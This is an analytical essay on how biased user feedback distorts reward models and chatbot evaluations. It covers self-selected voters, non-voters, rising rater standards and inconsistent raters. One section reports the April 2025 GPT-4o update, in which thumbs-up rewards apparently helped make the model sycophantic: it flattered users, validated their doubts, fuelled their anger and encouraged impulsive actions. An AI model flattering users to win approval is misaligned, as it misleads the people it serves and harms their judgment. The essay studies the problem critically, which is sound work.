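Choosing outputs at random stops the choice from favouring one output over another. It has no effect on who writes the prompts, which users vote, when they vote or whether they have a settled opinion. Some of these factors can bias feedback on all outputs about equally, so a comparison between two models can still be valid. They do more harm when a developer wants to estimate an approval rate, or to train a reward model for people and prompts outside the data.

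### Judging answers to one's own prompts

On most public sites, the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, so a prompt's purpose is correlated with its writer's taste. Suppose half of a site's prompts are about code, and programmers write 90% of these and 10% of the others. On any topic, 80% of programmers and 30% of other people prefer a terse answer. Terse answers will win 75% of the votes on coding prompts and 35% of the votes on other prompts. A reward model trained on these votes would learn to favor terse answers to coding prompts, although the topic doesn't affect anyone's preference in this example. If the site assigned prompts to visitors at random, terse answers would win 55% of the votes on both kinds of prompt.

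The mistake does no harm as long as the same people keep asking the same questions. Once beginners start asking for code, the reward model will score terse answers higher, even though only 30% of beginners want them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found failures of this kind in a simulation with crossed prompts and objectives, but the labels were synthetic.

Assigning prompts breaks the link, but people then have to judge answers to questions they never had. A stranger who reads "make this shorter" can't tell whether the writer needed a text message or an abstract. The experts in *Search Arena* agreed with the original users on only 68% of decisive votes. Missing context may explain some of the disagreement, but the experts may also have had different tastes, and some votes on both sides were probably close to random. A developer could find out more by having two strangers judge each pair of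 answers. If the strangers also agreed with each other 68% of the time, there would be little sign that the writers knew something they didn't, whereas 80% agreement would indicate that the writers were applying a standard strangers don't share.

A site can also collect both kinds of vote from the same person. After voting on answers to their own prompt, each visitor could judge answers to a prompt drawn at random from other visitors, shown with a line from its writer explaining what the answer was for. The analyst could then compare how the same people judge answers to their own prompts and to other people's. Visitors should be able to decline a prompt they don't understand, provided the site records that they declined.

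The two kinds of vote may differ most on flattery. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own business plan may enjoy praise that a stranger would find excessive. Participants in Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment chose flattering answers only about half the time, but they were judging answers to questions they hadn't asked, so the result is weak evidence of how people react to praise for their own ideas.

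### Users who don't vote

Rubin's condition that votes be missing at random fails if people's opinions affect whether they vote. Frauen and colleagues warn that selectively missing votes can distort a ranking, for example when annotators skip especially difficult or long answers. Assigning models at random doesn't prevent this. In the following example, a site randomly assigns each user to one of two models. The models satisfy equal shares of their users, but one model's mistakes are more annoying.

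| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who are satisfied | 80% | 80% |
| Satisfied users who press thumbs-up | 1% | 1% |
| Dissatisfied users who press thumbs-down | 4% | 1% |
| Thumbs-up per million conversations | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-down per million conversations | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Recorded approval | 50% | 80% |

*CausalRM* proposes a way to learn reward models from such observational feedback, which users choose to give. It uses inverse probability weighting, which divides each vote by the estimated probability that a user would give feedback on that response, and it also adjusts for errors in the votes. The paper reports gains of 49.2% and 32.7% on two safety benchmarks. The weights keep responses that attract many votes from dominating the training data. But they would not correct the approval rates in the table, where the probability of feedback is 1.6% for A and 1.0%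 for B. Dividing by these probabilities scales a model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes equally, so its approval rate doesn't change. To correct it, the analyst would need separate voting probabilities for satisfied and dissatisfied users, and the votes don't contain that information.

Some signals have no negative version at all. A user who copies an answer probably found it useful, but a user who doesn't copy it may be just as satisfied. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, assume that a copy requires two things: the user likes the answer, and the user is inclined to act. If q is the probability of the first and t the probability of the second, the probability of a copy is qt. The probability that a user who didn't copy the answer still liked it is

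q(1 − t)/(1 − qt).

The table applies this to two kinds of request that satisfy users equally often.

| Request | Satisfied | Would copy if satisfied | Copied | Satisfied among those who didn't copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 60% | 70% | 42% | 31% |
| Casual conversation | 60% | 5% | 3% | 59% |

A developer who counted every uncopied answer as a failure would conclude that the chatbot is terrible at conversation. Wang and colleagues developed ImplicitRM, a method that estimates q and t for each answer, uses them to divide the silent cases between satisfied and dissatisfied users, and then updates both estimates. They tested it on three public datasets by hiding most of the known labels. On UltraFeedback, the reward model explained 52% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 15% for a model trained with silence counted as dislike. The figures on HelpSteer were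 31% and 12%. The advantage on UltraFeedback was largest when only 10% of satisfied users acted, which is probably the most realistic setting they tested.

However, Wang and colleagues simulated which users acted, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when real users stay silent. Their proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that the estimated shares of satisfied and dissatisfied silent users are correct. This is a demanding assumption because the formula for a copy gives the same result if q and t are swapped. A copying rate of 3% could mean that 60% of users are satisfied and 5% of those act, or that 5% are satisfied and 60% of those act. Collecting more copying data wouldn't show which is right.

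A site can learn what some non-voters think by showing a rating request to a random half of its users. Suppose that among users who see no request, 2% vote, including 1% who approve, so recorded approval is 50%. Among those who see it, 30% vote, including 20% who approve. The request therefore adds votes from 28% of users, including 19% who approve, so approval among the added voters is 19/28, or 68%. Statisticians call the request an instrumental variable, which here means something that changes whether people vote but not what they think of the answer. The calculation also assumes that the request doesn't stop anyone from voting.

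Even when asked, 70% of users still don't vote. If all of them disapproved, the true approval rate would be 20%, and if all of them approved, it would be 90%. With only 2% of users voting, the possible range would run from 1% to 99%. These are extreme cases, but they show how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions about silent users. Following up with a random sample of silent users, perhaps for a small payment, would narrow the range further.

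Work on instrumental variables for alignment seems to be at an early stage. Frauen and colleagues cite one such method, which Xia and colleagues proposed in 2024 to remove confounding during training. Frauen's team lists ranges like the one above and explicit models of missing data as subjects for future research.

Feedback from self-selected users can still be useful for training. *WildReward* (2026) extracts 186,000 instances of feedback from WildChat, an archive of people's conversations with chatbots, and trains reward models on them without any comparisons. These models match or outperform conventional reward models, and improve with feedback from more users. This suggests that a developer who needs a working reward model shouldn't discard such feedback merely because it comes from a minority. It doesn't show that silent users share the opinions of those who respond, because conventional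 reward models have their own biases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. The company believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the problem.

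This was an early assessment, and OpenAI doesn't report the effect of each change. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The episode is good evidence that user votes can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much they contributed here.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in A/B tests, which normally assign users at random to one of two versions of a product. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new version. Its standard tests of model behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it required before a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to go with the positive numbers and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and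 on Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

Random assignment would not have prevented this mistake. The A/B tests may have correctly measured how much users liked the new version at the time. OpenAI also needed to know whether the answers were honest and good for people, and none of its measures captured that. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI did not say in either account whether non-voters had a different opinion, so the episode is evidence about a poorly chosen target quantity more than about missing votes.

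OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results are good. It also planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer. Volunteers may notice problems that don't show up in the metrics, but collecting the same thumbs-up votes from more people would only measure short-term approval more precisely. An A/B test would be more useful if it measured other outcomes in the same randomised groups. For example, readers who didn't write the prompts could check a random sample of answers for unwarranted agreement, or users could say a week later whether the advice had helped.

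### Standards that rise over time

Even if everyone voted, the same vote might mean something different a year later. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, an outside study of Arena, measures this. It uses 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that never changed, such as dated versions from OpenAI and models with published weights. Voters didn't know which models they were judging and could answer that both responses were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of about 17%. Among fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose in every one, and overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

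The researchers tested several other explanations for the rise. Harder prompts account for little of it, since adjusting for language, topic, difficulty and length reduced the rise only to 1.57 points a month. On easy, single-turn English prompts, it was still 1.30 points a month. The rise also appeared within periods when the site's interface stayed the same.

A change in who votes can't explain all of it either. Among voters seen over at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. Newcomers also became harsher. The share of "both are bad" among first votes rose by 1.25 points for each month later that voters arrived. The study identified voters by network address, so some of these "voters" may be several people. It also had no access to the text of the prompts, and its results don't show whether voters demanded better answers or just noticed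 more faults. But the pattern is consistent enough that rising standards are the most plausible explanation.

Rising standards can hide progress. By the study's ratings, a typical model on Arena in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes across the site was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end. A developer who judged progress by this share would have concluded that models had not improved.

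A change in users' standards, like a change in who votes, can make equally good models look different if the site shows them mostly at different times. For example, if approval of two such models falls from 70% in one month to 50% in the next because users become more demanding, the model shown mostly in the first month will look better.

| | First month | Second month | Plain average | Months weighted equally |
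|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 votes, 70% approve | 100 votes, 50% approve | 68% | 60% |
| Model B | 100 votes, 70% approve | 900 votes, 50% approve | 52% | 60% |

The 16-point gap between the plain averages is more than seven times its standard error, so an analyst would have no reason to attribute it to chance. Weighting the months equally removes the gap, but it also raises the standard error of each model's approval rate to about 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 if each model had received 500 votes a month. A site that expects standards to change should therefore keep each model's share of traffic fairly steady.

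Weighting doesn't help with a model that first appears in the second month, because nobody rated it in the first. In this case, the researchers recommend keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as a reference. If approval of the reference models fell by 20 points, the analyst can add 20 points to the new model's score to compare it with older results. The researchers tested this on eighteen unchanged models. For each one, they estimated the monthly changes from pairs that didn't include it, then subtracted these changes from its results. This reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points. A developer may not always want this correction, because if users really need better answers than they did last year, their current dissatisfaction is worth knowing.

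Side-by-side comparison avoids much of the problem. Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so if voters lower their opinion of every response by the same amount, the shift cancels. The 2024 Arena votes fit this prediction. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend, with a margin of error of about 2 points over more than seven months, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. However, the stronger model's share fell during the first months of the study, when there were few votes and few models.

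The shift doesn't cancel if it affects one response more than the other. For example, voters who tire of bullet points will turn against the model that uses more of them. Discarding "both are bad" votes can also change a comparison. Suppose hard and easy prompts are equally common, and model A wins 80% of votes on the hard ones and 40% on the easy ones, which is 60% overall. If rising standards turn half the votes on hard prompts into "both are bad", A's share of the remaining votes falls to 53%, even though voters' preferences between the two models haven't changed.

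### Raters without a settled preference

Comparisons and ratings assume that people have an opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often false, citing a 1964 study in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political questions at different times. Some people answer without having an opinion, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Others form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

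In PRISM, some people scored the same or very similar exchanges more than once. In 20% of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored a standard friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, then 50, then 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harmfulness ratings, 16.7% of ratings on prompts with the same meaning but different wording differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

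These are scores on a scale, which are probably less stable than choices between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, do reflect stable preferences. The evidence on rewording also comes from only three sets of equivalent prompts. But inattention can't be the whole explanation, as they argue, because inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

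In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, which is why removing inconsistent people changed so many majority verdicts. Inconsistent ratings would be fairly harmless if they only added random noise. If one vote in five were a coin flip, a true win rate of 70% would become 66%, and the better response would still win. Part of the link between consistency and harm ratings may come from the scale itself. Someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100 will almost never give the same prompt two ratings 15 points apart, so a consistency filter will tend to keep people with extreme views. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. Until someone tests this, a developer who filters should report the results with and without the filter.

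Screening people in advance is unlikely to work, because age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. A better approach is to assign several raters to the same comparison and give some of them the comparison twice. If 100 people vote once and split evenly, half may firmly prefer each response, or all 100 may be guessing. Repeated votes distinguish these cases. Let p be a rater's own probability of choosing the first response. If votes are independent,

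(chance that a rater repeats their vote) − (chance that two raters agree) = 2 × Var(p),

where Var(p) is the variance of p across raters. With an even split between firm opinions, raters always repeat their vote and two raters agree half the time, so the variance is 0.25, the largest possible value. If everyone is guessing, both chances are 50% and the variance is zero. The first result calls for finding out what distinguishes the two groups, which a reward model that ignores the rater's identity can't do. The second suggests giving the comparison little weight.

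A developer collecting 10,000 comparisons would need to use only 500 of them as repeats to measure how often raters repeat their votes to within about 3.5 percentage points. The repeats should come long enough after the first vote that raters don't answer from memory. Repeats can't reveal raters who consistently misunderstand the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of different raters taking "helpful" to mean informative, emotionally supportive or practical. Each rater may vote consistently, so the developer has to ask them what they thought the word meant.

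Random assignment of raters to comparisons matters too. NVIDIA couldn't tell whether its two contractors trained annotators differently or gave them different prompts. If both contractors had judged the same randomly chosen comparisons, any difference in their verdicts beyond chance would have come from the annotators or their instructions.

Raters who agree may still share a bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that working for long periods under stressful or distressing conditions may gradually change people's preferences. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could change in the same way, and averaging would not remove the bias. This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk don't claim to have measured the effect. A developer could test it by randomising the order of tasks within each shift, so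 that some people judge a given comparison before a run of disturbing material and others judge it afterwards.
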